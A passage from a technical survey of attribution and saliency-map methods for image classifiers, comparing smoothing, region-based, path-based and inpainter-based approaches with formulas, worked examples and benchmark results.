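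Results from different papers are also hard to combine. Muzellec and colleagues report nearly equal DiffID scores for SmoothGrad (0.23) and IG (0.24) on a ResNet50, whereas Myana and colleagues find a wide gap. The networks and the details of the tests differ, and either could explain the disagreement. Muzellec and colleagues also used μFidelity, which removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in the output matches the importance assigned to them in the map. Filtering out high frequencies raised the raw gradient's DiffID from 0.18 to 0.28 but barely changed its μFidelity, which went from 0.40 to 0.39. They explain that μFidelity favours high frequencies, since even random maps score better on it when they are more speckled. Their DiffID gain should also be discounted somewhat, because they chose the strength of the filter to maximise DiffID, although on a separate set of images.

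Sarpong and Commey trace many such conflicts to each method's assumptions. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. They recommend that papers state the assumptions behind any map they report. For tests of generative models, those assumptions include the fill used for scoring, since switching from black pixels to an inpainter can bias the comparison towards one kind of map.

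## Smoother and region-based maps made without a generative model

Several methods make cleaner maps using only the classifier and the photograph. They need no extra training, and some take barely longer than IG. A generative method has to beat them to show that its cleaner maps are due to the generative model.

Some of these methods produce smooth maps by averaging the classifier's behaviour over many similar images, so the smoothness reflects something about the classifier. Others make neighbouring pixels share a score, whatever the classifier does. The chessboard classifier from the previous section, whose score is the sum of every second pixel, helps to tell the two kinds of method apart. Its correct map is a chessboard, so a method that returns a smooth map for it has imposed the smoothness.

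### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph many times, computes the raw gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed a photograph into another that looked identical and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the derivatives varied widely. They concluded that a local average of the derivatives is more meaningful than the derivative at one exact point.

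With enough copies, the average is the exact gradient of another function. The average of the derivatives equals the derivative of the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\right] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\left[S_c(x+\varepsilon)\right] = \nabla \tilde S_c(x)$$

Here $\tilde S_c(x)$ is the average class score over all noisy copies of $x$. This is equivalent to applying a Gaussian blur to the class score as a function of the image, not to the image itself or the map.

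For example, suppose a model with one input $x$ has the score $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$. The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.1, but the slope is $1 + 10\cos(100x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise added to $x$, with a standard deviation of 0.05, multiplies the cosine term by $e^{-(100 \times 0.05)^2/2} = e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004. The averaged slope is then within 0.00004 of 1, the slope of the overall trend.

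That figure assumes unlimited copies. With 50 copies, the typical sampling error in this example is about 1, as large as the slope. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 copies, but they judged this by eye. Some of the speckle left in a SmoothGrad map may therefore be sampling error.

Taking absolute values can break the identity. Displaying magnitudes makes sense because a white ball on a dark background gives positive derivatives and a dark ball on a bright background gives negative ones, though both are evidence for "ball". The map still describes the blurred score if the software averages the derivatives before dropping the sign. If it drops the sign first, the positive and negative swings no longer cancel, and the map mostly records how much each derivative fluctuates. In the example, the average absolute slope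 is 6.40 instead of 1. For the ripple alone, $0.1\sin(100x)$, it is 6.37, although the average slope is nearly 0.

Squaring the gradients before averaging them has the same effect. SmoothGrad-Squared, a comparison method in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021), does this and gives 51 with the trend and 50 without it. Averaging squares did well in the ROAR retraining test described earlier, but that result doesn't support the blurred-score interpretation.

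SmoothGrad passes the chessboard check because the classifier's gradient is the same for every noisy copy, so the average is still a chessboard and the unused pixels still get zero. On a real network, any smoothing comes from how the network responds to noisy images, which can be some way from the data manifold. Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, again chosen by eye, and found that the best level depended on the image.

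The method takes about 50 backward passes instead of one. Combining it with IG also loses completeness, because the averaged attributions add up to the mean score of the noisy copies minus the baseline's score, instead of the photograph's score minus the baseline's. A related approach averages IG over random baseline images. Adding noise during training, or training on adversarial examples, can also produce cleaner gradients, but the map then explains a different classifier.

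### Scoring regions instead of pixels

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's output near one image. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, apply it to photographs by first dividing them into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME then greys out random sets of superpixels, records the class probability $f(z)$ for each altered copy and fits a linear model $g$ that minimises

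$$\sum_z \pi(z)\left(f(z) - g(z)\right)^2, \qquad g(z) = w_0 + \sum_k w_k z_k$$

The value $z_k$ is 1 if superpixel $k$ is visible and 0 if it is grey. The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Every pixel in superpixel $k$ receives the score $w_k$. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of superpixels with a nonzero $w_k$, and they set this limit to ten in their image examples.

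LIME handles redundant evidence better than occlusion. When either of two regions is enough for a score of 1, occlusion gives both regions 0, because hiding one leaves the score unchanged. For two such superpixels, LIME can use four copies of the image, which score 0 with both hidden and 1 otherwise. If the copies are weighted equally, the best linear fit gives each superpixel ½, though no linear model can match all four scores exactly.

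The map can't be finer than the superpixels, and for the chessboard classifier it would be constant within each one. The segmentation also determines which regions the later steps can score, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines this dependence for scanned pages. Some classifier behaviour doesn't depend on any particular region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", a behaviour that no set of visible and hidden superpixels can explain.

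LIME needs many classifier calls. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) ran it with the default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered copies, and also tested a version with an inpainter. In 2016, explaining one prediction of an Inception network took Ribeiro and colleagues about 10 minutes.

XRAI scores regions with IG instead. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) argued in *XRAI* that IG is more reliable for groups of pixels than for single ones. They constructed two-pixel images whose score peaks when both pixels equal 127 and falls sharply if either changes, so both matter equally at the peak. IG sometimes gave one pixel no credit because of how the score behaved far from the peak, but the two attributions always added up to the same total.

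The method segments the photograph six times, from fine to coarse, and widens each segment by five pixels so that it includes its own edges. It computes IG from a black and a white baseline image, so that black pixels can get credit too. It then builds up a mask $M$, at each step adding the segment $s$ with the highest average attribution $A_i$ over the pixels not yet covered:

$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|}\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

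The order in which segments join the mask is their ranking.

Completeness justifies adding up the scores within a region. In one illustration, adding a dog to a photograph of a cat lowers the probability of "cat" from 1.0 to 0.6. The dog's pixels should then sum to −0.4, even if some of them have positive scores. A background region whose positive and negative scores cancel drops down the ranking. This part of the map's tidiness comes from the classifier, but the outlines come from the segmentation algorithm, which uses only the photograph. A pixel the classifier doesn't use therefore still shares the rank of the segment it is in, even if that segment is important.

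On ImageNet photographs with annotated outlines, XRAI reached a localisation AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.729 for IG with the same two baseline images and 0.742 for Grad-CAM. Kapishnikov and colleagues also revealed the top regions in a blurred photograph and recorded the classifier's confidence. They used compressed file size to measure how much of the photograph was visible, because counting pixels would penalise connected regions. On a ResNet50, XRAI scored 0.749, IG 0.575 and Grad-CAM 0.760. XRAI clearly improves on IG in this second test, but not on Grad-CAM, which takes much less computation.

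Region-based maps work poorly for some images. In the retina test from the later Guided IG paper, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that XRAI lowered IG's agreement with annotators from 0.833 to 0.793. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to explain why a network predicted that users would see a screen element as tappable. It warns that region summaries may leave out important details and that users needed practice to read the maps.

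### Averaging gradients within superpixels

The simplest region method computes a gradient map and replaces each pixel's score with the average over its superpixel. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*. They wanted more stable maps, because two networks trained on different halves of the same data often give quite different gradient maps for the same photograph.

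For a pixel $i$ in superpixel $S_k$, the new score is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{j \in S_k} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j}$$

The stability argument compares the trained network with an ideal one trained on unlimited data. Let $e$ be the difference between their gradient maps. Averaging within superpixels reduces the squared size of this difference by

$$\sum_k |S_k|\,\mathrm{Var}(e|_{S_k})$$

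If two pixels in a group have errors of 3 and −1, the total squared error is 10. After averaging, both errors are 1 and the total is 2. The reduction of 8 is the group size, 2, times the variance of the original errors, 4. Since a variance can't be negative, averaging never increases the total squared error.

The proof works for any grouping, even random groups or a single group covering the whole image. A completely flat map would be very stable but useless. The error also measures distance from the ideal network's averaged map, so a smaller error does not mean the map better describes the network a developer actually has. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that instability may matter less for debugging, where the map should reflect one specific network.

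As a useful control, they compared superpixels with squares and random groups, keeping the number of groups the same. The results below are percentages for the raw gradient on 200 ImageNet photographs. DiffID is calculated from the reported deletion and insertion scores.

| Grouping | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | DiffID | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 14.0 | 54.2 | 40.2 | 27.9 |
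| Superpixels | 13.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 27.2 |
| Squares | 21.4 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 26.8 |
| Random groups | 23.0 | 42.9 | 19.9 | 24.1 |

Following the outlines in the photograph helps, and grouping alone doesn't explain the gain, since squares have a lower DiffID than single pixels. But almost all of the improvement is in insertion, where superpixels reveal recognisable parts of the object. μFidelity falls slightly. With IG, superpixels raised insertion from 60.5 to 64.4 but worsened deletion from 11.3 to 13.4.

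The method needs little extra computation, since one gradient is enough, but it lowers resolution and violates the dummy property. On the chessboard classifier, if a superpixel has equal numbers of used and unused pixels, all of them get a score of ½, including the unused ones. When the method averages IG scores, completeness still holds because averaging leaves each superpixel's total unchanged. Gong and colleagues found that 1,000 to 2,000 groups per photograph worked well in their experiments, and that very large superpixels reduced both stability and μFidelity.

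### Optimised masks

Instead of testing fixed regions, a computer can search for the region that matters. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) introduced this approach with a mask $m$ whose values range from 0, for removed, to 1, for kept. A typical objective is

$$\min_m \; S_c\big(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot b\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_i (1 - m_i) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(m)$$

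Here $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $b$ is a replacement such as a blurred copy. The first term rewards masks that lower the class score, the second penalises the area removed, and the third penalises total variation. Gradient descent adjusts the mask over many passes through the network.

The third term imposes smoothness directly. In the earlier example of eight values in a row, the alternating pattern had a total variation 6 higher than the solid block. It is therefore chosen as the mask over the block only if it lowers the score by over $6\lambda_2$ more than the block does. For the chessboard classifier, a large enough $\lambda_2$ always produces a block.

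The result also depends on how the penalties balance. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this by fixing the visible area $a$ and choosing the mask that gives the highest response, from a set $\mathcal{M}$ of sufficiently smooth masks:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \mathrm{area}(m) = a} S_c(m \otimes x)$$

Here $m \otimes x$ is the image with only the part selected by the mask preserved. Repeating the search for several areas gives the smallest $a$ at which a mask in $\mathcal{M}$ brings the response to a chosen threshold. This removes the balancing problem, but the set $\mathcal{M}$ still determines how smooth the mask must be. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) warns that smooth masks may miss the fine textures that matter in medical diagnosis.

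SEAMS, a method from 2026, has no smoothness penalty. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, search for a small set of pixels that is sufficient to preserve the network's output. They start with one unrestricted number $\ell_i$ per pixel and convert these numbers into a mask:

$$u = \mathrm{softplus}(\ell), \qquad M = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{u}{\mathrm{mean}(u)},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

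The budget $\alpha$ limits how much of the image can stay visible. Raising one pixel's value lowers the share left for the others, and most mask values end up close to 0 or 1. The removed pixels are replaced with a mixture of two altered copies of the same photograph, one heavily blurred and one distorted by rotation, swirling and colour changes. The search then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\left\lVert g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde x)) - g(x)\right\rVert^2 + \lambda\alpha$$

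where $\tilde x$ is the composite image, $g$ is the output to preserve, such as a class probability, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a random crop, rotation, flip, blur or colour change. These random changes make it hard for a pixel-fine pattern to survive, so the method still favours coarser shapes indirectly.

The masks depend on the network. Repeating the search with different random seeds on one vision transformer gave masks with an average IoU of 0.62 and a correlation of 0.84. Masks from that transformer and a convolutional network had an IoU of 0.13 and a correlation of 0.27. In a separate check, masks made before and after randomising every weight had an IoU of only 0.04, but their correlation was 0.28, about the same as between the two trained networks. Some of the resemblance between masks therefore probably comes from the photograph.

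For the class probability of the smaller transformer, SEAMS had an insertion AUC of 0.822 and a deletion AUC of 0.257, a difference (DiffID) of 0.565. On a larger transformer, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from their neighbours with added noise. The average class probability was 74.2% for SEAMS, 51.0% for IG and 14.3% for SmoothGrad, but this test favours SEAMS because SEAMS optimises for what it measures.

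A region can also be sufficient for a classification without including every pixel that contributes to it. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS may highlight only one or a few strawberries because these are enough for the classification. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the classifier ignores a pixel. The highlighted pixels are also sufficient only in combination with the blurred and distorted background used in the search.

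Computing each mask in the comparison took 6,000 forward and backward passes, or about 49 seconds, whereas IG took 1.2 seconds. A shorter search of 600 passes took 4.9 seconds and did better on the top-10% test, with 79.6% against 73.1% for the longer search on a subset of 100 images. A longer search makes the mask sparser, so the mask ranks fewer pixels.

### Averaging over random masks

RISE needs neither gradients nor a search. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate a small grid of random zeros and ones, enlarge it to the size of the photograph with smooth interpolation and shift it by a random amount. They multiply the photograph by this mask, record the class probability and repeat with many masks. The map is the average of the masks $M_k$, weighted by the probabilities:

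$$R_i = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_k)\,M_k(i)$$

If the masks contained only zeros and ones, $R_i$ would estimate the mean probability when pixel $i$ is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows.

This definition gives credit to unused pixels. For example, a classifier with the score $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ ignores a third input, $x_3$. If each input is visible half the time, the mean score is 1 when the first input is visible and ¾ when the third is. Subtracting the overall mean of ¾ would correct the third input's score to zero without changing the ranking. Neighbouring pixels would still get nearly the same score, because they are visible in nearly the same masks.

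The smoothness of a RISE map therefore comes largely from the masks. With a grid of 7 by 7 cells on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so the map can't show detail much finer than that. The chessboard classifier would get an almost flat map. Petsiuk and colleagues chose coarse masks because hiding pixels independently can change the output in misleading ways and would take far more samples to cover the possible masks.

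Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed the deletion and insertion tests. They start insertion from a blurred photograph because the classifier can mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. A region's sharp edges can add evidence that wasn't in the photograph. RISE's soft masks reduce this problem but don't remove it.

### Changing the path of Integrated Gradients

IG can also produce cleaner maps by following a different path. Path methods keep completeness and the dummy property, so they can't simply spread credit over neighbouring pixels. For the chessboard classifier, the derivatives are constant, so every path between the same endpoints gives the same map. The choice of path can matter only when the derivatives change along the way, as they do in real networks. The path then determines how pixels share the credit for their joint effects.

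At each step, Guided IG computes the gradient, selects the 10% of pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives among those that have not reached their final value, and moves only these towards the photograph. In the Guided IG paper, Kapishnikov and colleagues derive this rule as a practical approximation to minimising the total absolute credit along the path, so the method is partly designed to produce low-noise maps.

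An example of this effect is the score $x_1x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The score rises from 0 to 1.5. At the start, the derivatives are ½ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so Guided IG moves $x_2$ first. The score stays at 0 during this move, so $x_2$ gets no credit. Then $x_1$ moves and gets all 1.5. Ordinary IG gives 1 to $x_1$ and ½ to $x_2$. Both results satisfy completeness, but Guided IG gives a sparser map because it assigns the whole joint effect to the input that moved last.

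The path can also stray far from the straight line, so Kapishnikov and colleagues add anchors, points on the line that the path must pass through. On retina images, agreement with annotators was 0.619 without anchors and 0.863 with 20 of them, compared with 0.833 for IG. On ImageNet with an Inception network, agreement was higher without anchors (0.712) than with them (0.696). The method computes about as many gradients as IG, but each step depends on the previous one, so the steps for one image can't run in parallel.

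Blur IG starts with a heavily blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it. Xu and colleagues write $L(t)$ for the photograph at blur level $t$ and compute

$$R_i = \int_{t_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial S_c(L(t))}{\partial L_i}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial t}\,dt, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial t} = \frac{1}{4}\nabla^2 L$$

The Laplacian $\nabla^2 L$ compares each pixel with its neighbours. It is zero in flat areas and large near edges, so the path gives more weight to edges of the right size even before the classifier's gradient is applied. Flat parts of an object therefore tend to receive little attribution, even if the classifier depends on them.

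Xu and colleagues argue that a path of Gaussian blurring should only destroy features, because blurring never makes a local bright spot brighter or a dark spot darker. A path from a random noise image can create new features, and in their starfish example it led IG to highlight spurious areas outside the object. Their method doesn't require the user to choose a separate baseline image, though the user must still set the maximum blur.

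The path also shows the scale at which the network recognizes an object. For a steel arch bridge, most of the credit arose while the blur fell from a standard deviation of 6 pixels to 3. For a Maltese dog, it arose between 3 and 0, which suggests that the network needed finer detail to identify the breed. In another example, Blur IG highlighted the label on a carton of eggnog, whereas IG and Grad-CAM highlighted the top. The label did seem to matter, because the network classified similar containers without it as water jugs.

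Spectral IG adds large patterns before small ones without blurring. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* applies the singular value decomposition to the difference between the photograph and the baseline image, separately for each colour:

$$x - x' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each component is a pattern formed by multiplying a column of values by a row of values, and its singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. In photographs, strong components usually carry the broad layout and weak ones the fine texture. Component $i$ begins to enter at

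$$s_i = (1-\omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

and is complete at $s_i + \omega$. With the paper's setting of $\omega = 0.4$, the strongest component enters between 0 and 0.4 of the way along the path. One half as strong enters between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest enter between about 0.6 and 1. With $\omega = 1$, all components enter together and the method is ordinary IG.

The first $k$ components give the best rank-$k$ approximation of the full difference, measured by squared error. This property concerns the photograph, and the paper states that it does not guarantee a faithful map. The method takes slightly longer than IG, at 1.21 seconds per image compared with 1.05.

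The paper tested all three paths on ImageNet with an InceptionV3 network.

| Method | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | DiffID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.278 | 0.140 | 0.138 |
| IG | 0.307 | 0.116 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | 0.379 | 0.076 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.396 | 0.048 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.426 | 0.048 | 0.378 |

All three improved both insertion and deletion, whereas smoothing a map can improve one at the expense of the other. Spectral IG's DiffID was nearly double IG's, and both used the same black baseline image. But Blur IG started from a blurred image, so its gain could come from the baseline as well as the path.

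The advantage varies with the data. On flower photographs with a VGG16 network, DiffID was 0.322 for Spectral IG, 0.318 for IG, 0.312 for Blur IG and 0.259 for Guided IG. On pets with a ResNet18, Blur IG scored higher than Spectral IG (0.546 against 0.521). The ranking also depends on the test. In the Guided IG paper, Guided IG with 20 anchors beat Blur IG on an Inception network in agreement with annotators (0.696 against 0.662) and in the test that reveals the top regions (0.546 against 0.501).

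## Replacing pixels with generated content to see what the classifier needs

Occlusion, LIME and optimised masks usually replace pixels with grey, blurred or distorted ones. An inpainter can fill the removed region instead, to test what the classifier would output if that region could contain anything plausible.

### Removal as an average over plausible contents

Split an image $x$ into a region $x_r$ and the rest, $x_{\setminus r}$. Removing the region means averaging the class probability over everything the region might have contained, given the rest:

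$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x'_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\left[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x'_r)\,\right]$$

The region's score in the map is the drop from $p(c \mid x)$ to the average probability of class $c$ over the region's possible contents. The true distribution of these contents is unknown, so a generative model approximates it, and a few samples from the model give an estimate of the average.

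Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of "dog", and we test a patch on the dog's flank. Filling the patch with grey lowers the probability to 0.30, so the patch scores 0.60. If an inpainter fills the patch instead, three different fills give probabilities of 0.88, 0.84 and 0.86. Their average is 0.86, so the patch scores only 0.04.

The grey square makes the flank look crucial, perhaps because the classifier's training images included no dogs with square holes in them. The inpainter instead fills the gap with fur, based on the head and legs around it. The low score of 0.04 therefore means that the flank adds little information to the rest of the photograph, though the classifier may still use it.

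The probability falls only when the removed region is so large that the rest of the image no longer suggests a dog. If the whole dog is removed, the inpainter might fill the space with lawn, dropping the probability to 0.05. The whole dog would then score 0.85, even though each small patch of it scored close to zero. A search for influential regions will therefore tend to find whole objects or distinctive parts, even without a smoothness penalty.

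Some of this clustering comes from the regularity of photographs rather than from the classifier. The map would show blocks even for the chessboard classifier, because an inpainter can restore single pixels from their neighbours.

### Prediction difference analysis

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) computed this average with a very simple model of images. Its method, prediction difference analysis, extends a 2008 technique that removed one input at a time and drew replacement values independently of the other inputs. Ignoring the other inputs is a poor approximation for photographs, because a pixel depends heavily on its neighbours.

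A window of 10 by 10 pixels slides across the photograph. At each position, the method draws ten fillings from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, conditioned on the other pixels of a surrounding 14 by 14 patch. It averages the class probabilities for the ten fillings and compares the average with the original probability on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{WE}_r = \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c \mid x) - \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c \mid x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \mathrm{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

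This is the weight of evidence, which in the dog example is 4.39 for the grey fill and 0.55 for the in-fills. A negative value marks evidence against the class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face supported the classification and parts of the body counted against it, probably because the classifier associated them with its second choice, a white wolf. Each pixel's value is the average over all the windows that contain it.

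Zintgraf and colleagues also tried fillings copied from the same place in other photographs, but fillings conditioned on the surrounding pixels gave maps that concentrated more on the object. In a picture of a saxophone, the copied fillings gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. With conditional fillings, a pixel scores highly only if it affects the classification and is hard to predict from its neighbours. Their only evidence for the improvement is example maps, and they did not measure faithfulness.

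The method's weak point is the normal distribution, which, according to *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018), models natural images badly and ignores everything beyond the local patch. A small window in the middle of a large object is also surrounded by more of the same object, so the method can never remove the whole object. It is also slow, taking an average of 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, an early and fairly small network, and 70 minutes for the larger VGG.

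### FIDO

Sliding a window also misses evidence that lies in several separate places. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) replaced the window with a search over masks of any shape, a method they called FIDO ("fill in the dropout region").

FIDO gives each pixel $u$ its own probability $\theta_u$ of staying in the image. All the probabilities start at 0.5. At each step, FIDO draws a batch of random masks, in which $z_u = 1$ keeps a pixel and $z_u = 0$ drops it. An inpainter sees the kept pixels and generates an image $\hat x$, which supplies the dropped ones:

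$$z_u \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\theta_u), \qquad \phi(x, z) = z \odot x + (1 - z) \odot \hat x$$

The classifier then scores the composite image by its log-odds, $s = \log p - \log(1-p)$. FIDO can pursue either of two objectives. The deletion objective looks for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the score:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\,s(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda \sum_u (1 - z_u)\Big]$$

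The preservation objective looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the inpainter replaces everything else:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[-s(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda \sum_u z_u\Big]$$

The paper's formulas swap the two penalties, which contradicts its definition of $z$ and its description in words. The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ applies to each pixel, so at the usual value of 0.001, keeping 1,000 more pixels improves the objective only if it raises the log-odds by more than 1, for example by taking the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. The final map is $\theta$ for preservation and $1 - \theta$ for deletion.

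Gradients can't pass through a random choice between 0 and 1, so FIDO computes its updates with a smooth approximation of that choice. The search runs for 300 batches and takes about a minute per image on one graphics processor. Because FIDO draws whole masks, it can detect when two distant regions matter only together.

Chang and colleagues preferred preservation because deletion produced more stray marks in the maps. Raising the probability of one particular class is harder than lowering it, because any of the 999 other classes can take its place when it falls. The many ways to lower it include small patterns that fool the classifier without removing any real evidence.

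### What the inpainter contributed to FIDO

The main test covered all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with a ResNet as the classifier. For localisation, Chang and colleagues drew the smallest box around the highlighted pixels and counted an error if its IoU with the annotated box was 0.5 or less. They also used the saliency metric, which crops the photograph to this box, enlarges the crop to full size and computes

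$$\log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p(c \mid \text{crop})$$

where $a$ is the box's share of the image area. Lower is better. A crop covering a quarter of the photograph with a class probability of 0.8 scores −1.16, whereas the whole photograph with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11.

| Method | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO, mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| FIDO, blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
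| FIDO, average of nearby kept pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| FIDO, VAE inpainter | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| FIDO, GAN inpainter | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Raw gradient | 52.1% | 0.577 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9% | 0.433 |
| Box in the centre of the image | 46.9% | 0.414 |

The GAN inpainter's maps score by far the best on the saliency metric and the worst on localisation. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the maps marking only small, informative parts of an object, while annotators outline all of it. That is plausible, but the saliency metric gives better scores to small boxes, and a box placed in the centre regardless of the image's content beats most of the maps. Averaging nearby pixels, which requires no trained model, gives better localisation than either inpainter.

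A third test removed pixels in order of their scores and filled the gaps with the GAN inpainter. As expected, the maps made with the same inpainter needed the fewest removals to lower the log-odds. More convincingly, FIDO maps made with the VAE or with the average of nearby pixels also did better than those made with mean colour, blur or noise.

An ablation on 1,000 photographs tests the effects of the inpainter and the search method separately. The older search optimises a single mask with continuous values, as in the mask methods described earlier. An inpainter must be given the exact set of missing pixels, so Chang and colleagues had to apply a threshold to that mask. The table shows results for the threshold that gave the best saliency metric.

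| Search | Saliency metric, blur | Saliency metric, GAN inpainter |
|---|---|---|
| Single continuous mask | 1.097 | 0.535 |
| FIDO | 0.763 | −0.092 |

With blur, changing the search improved the metric by 0.33. Adding the inpainter to FIDO improved it by a further 0.86, so the inpainter contributed most of the gain. Localisation again worsened as the metric improved, with an error of 48.7% for FIDO with blur and 52.1% with the inpainter.

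### Inpainters in sliding patches, LIME and masks

Changing only the fill in an existing method measures the inpainter's effect more cleanly. Agarwal and Nguyen, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, did this with three methods: a sliding grey patch, LIME and an optimised mask. They explained two ResNet-50 classifiers, one for ImageNet and one for the scene-photograph dataset Places365, using 2,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. Their inpainter was DeepFill-v1, the same GAN that FIDO used.

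They first checked that the inpainter removes information. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole and used another classifier, Inception-v3, to identify the species. It was right for 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% when the fill was a blur, 13.3% when it was grey, which leaves the bird's outline visible, and 8.9% when the inpainter generated it.

The table shows the ImageNet results. For all three measures, lower is better.

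| Method | Fill | Localisation error | Deletion AUC | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | Grey | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.377 |
| Sliding patch | Inpainter | 38.95% | 0.177 | 0.312 |
| LIME | Grey | 28.05% | 0.136 | 0.119 |
| LIME | Inpainter | 26.55% | 0.117 | 0.116 |
| Optimised mask | Blur | 24.4% | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| Optimised mask | Inpainter | 24.03% | 0.131 | 0.054 |
| FIDO | Inpainter | 27.9% | 0.164 | 0.107 |

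The inpainter improved every method on every measure. The deletion results are the most persuasive because that test sets removed pixels to zero instead of reusing the inpainter. But LIME's saliency metric hardly improved, and the optimised mask's localisation improved by less than half a percentage point. The sliding patch still performed poorly with the inpainter, localising objects no better than a box around the whole image. LIME had the best deletion score, although the paper's text lists the optimised mask as best.

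Adding the inpainter to the original optimised-mask method did not make its maps more accurate, so Agarwal and Nguyen also changed the method. They dropped the penalties on size and total variation and let the mask grow two entries at a time until the class probability reached chance. With blur as the fill, these changes alone reduced the localisation error from 29.35% to 24.4%, far more than the inpainter did afterwards.

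The study also shows how grey fills can add a false signal to a map. As a large grey patch moved towards a nail in one photograph, the probability of "nail" began to fall well before the patch touched the nail, which left a wide halo in the map. Across 1,000 photographs, patches outside the object's bounding box changed the probability by an average of 0.09 when filled with grey and 0.04 when filled by the inpainter. This is direct evidence that in-filling can make a map cleaner by removing a false signal.

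LIME's greyed-out copies caused a different error. The classifier labelled about a fifth of them "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). When nearly every altered copy of a dog image gets a near-zero probability of "dog", the linear model has little variation to fit, so the map changes from one random seed to the next.

Filling removed superpixels with an inpainter instead of grey made LIME's maps more repeatable. Across five seeds, their structural similarity (1 for identical images) rose from 0.553 to 0.647 with 50 superpixels and from 0.163 to 0.371 with 150. In-filling also made the sliding patch's maps more alike across patch sizes by this measure (0.781 against 0.698), but their rank correlation fell from 0.404 to 0.317. LIME's maps were more repeatable with grey on many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects, while the inpainter helped most with scenes, close-ups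 and tiny objects.

Agarwal and Nguyen reject FIDO's preservation objective. Preservation often leaves only the object, so the inpainter has to generate everything around it, which DeepFill-v1 was not trained to do. In their tests on birds, it added feathers and beaks to the background. Deletion only requires the inpainter to generate a plausible background where the object was. FIDO did worse than their optimised mask on all three measures, but the objective may not be the only reason, because the two methods also search differently. Scores from the two papers are also hard to compare. FIDO's localisation error is 57.0% in its own paper and 27.9% in Agarwal and Nguyen's, where they tuned the threshold for drawing the box.

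### How much clustering comes from the mask grid

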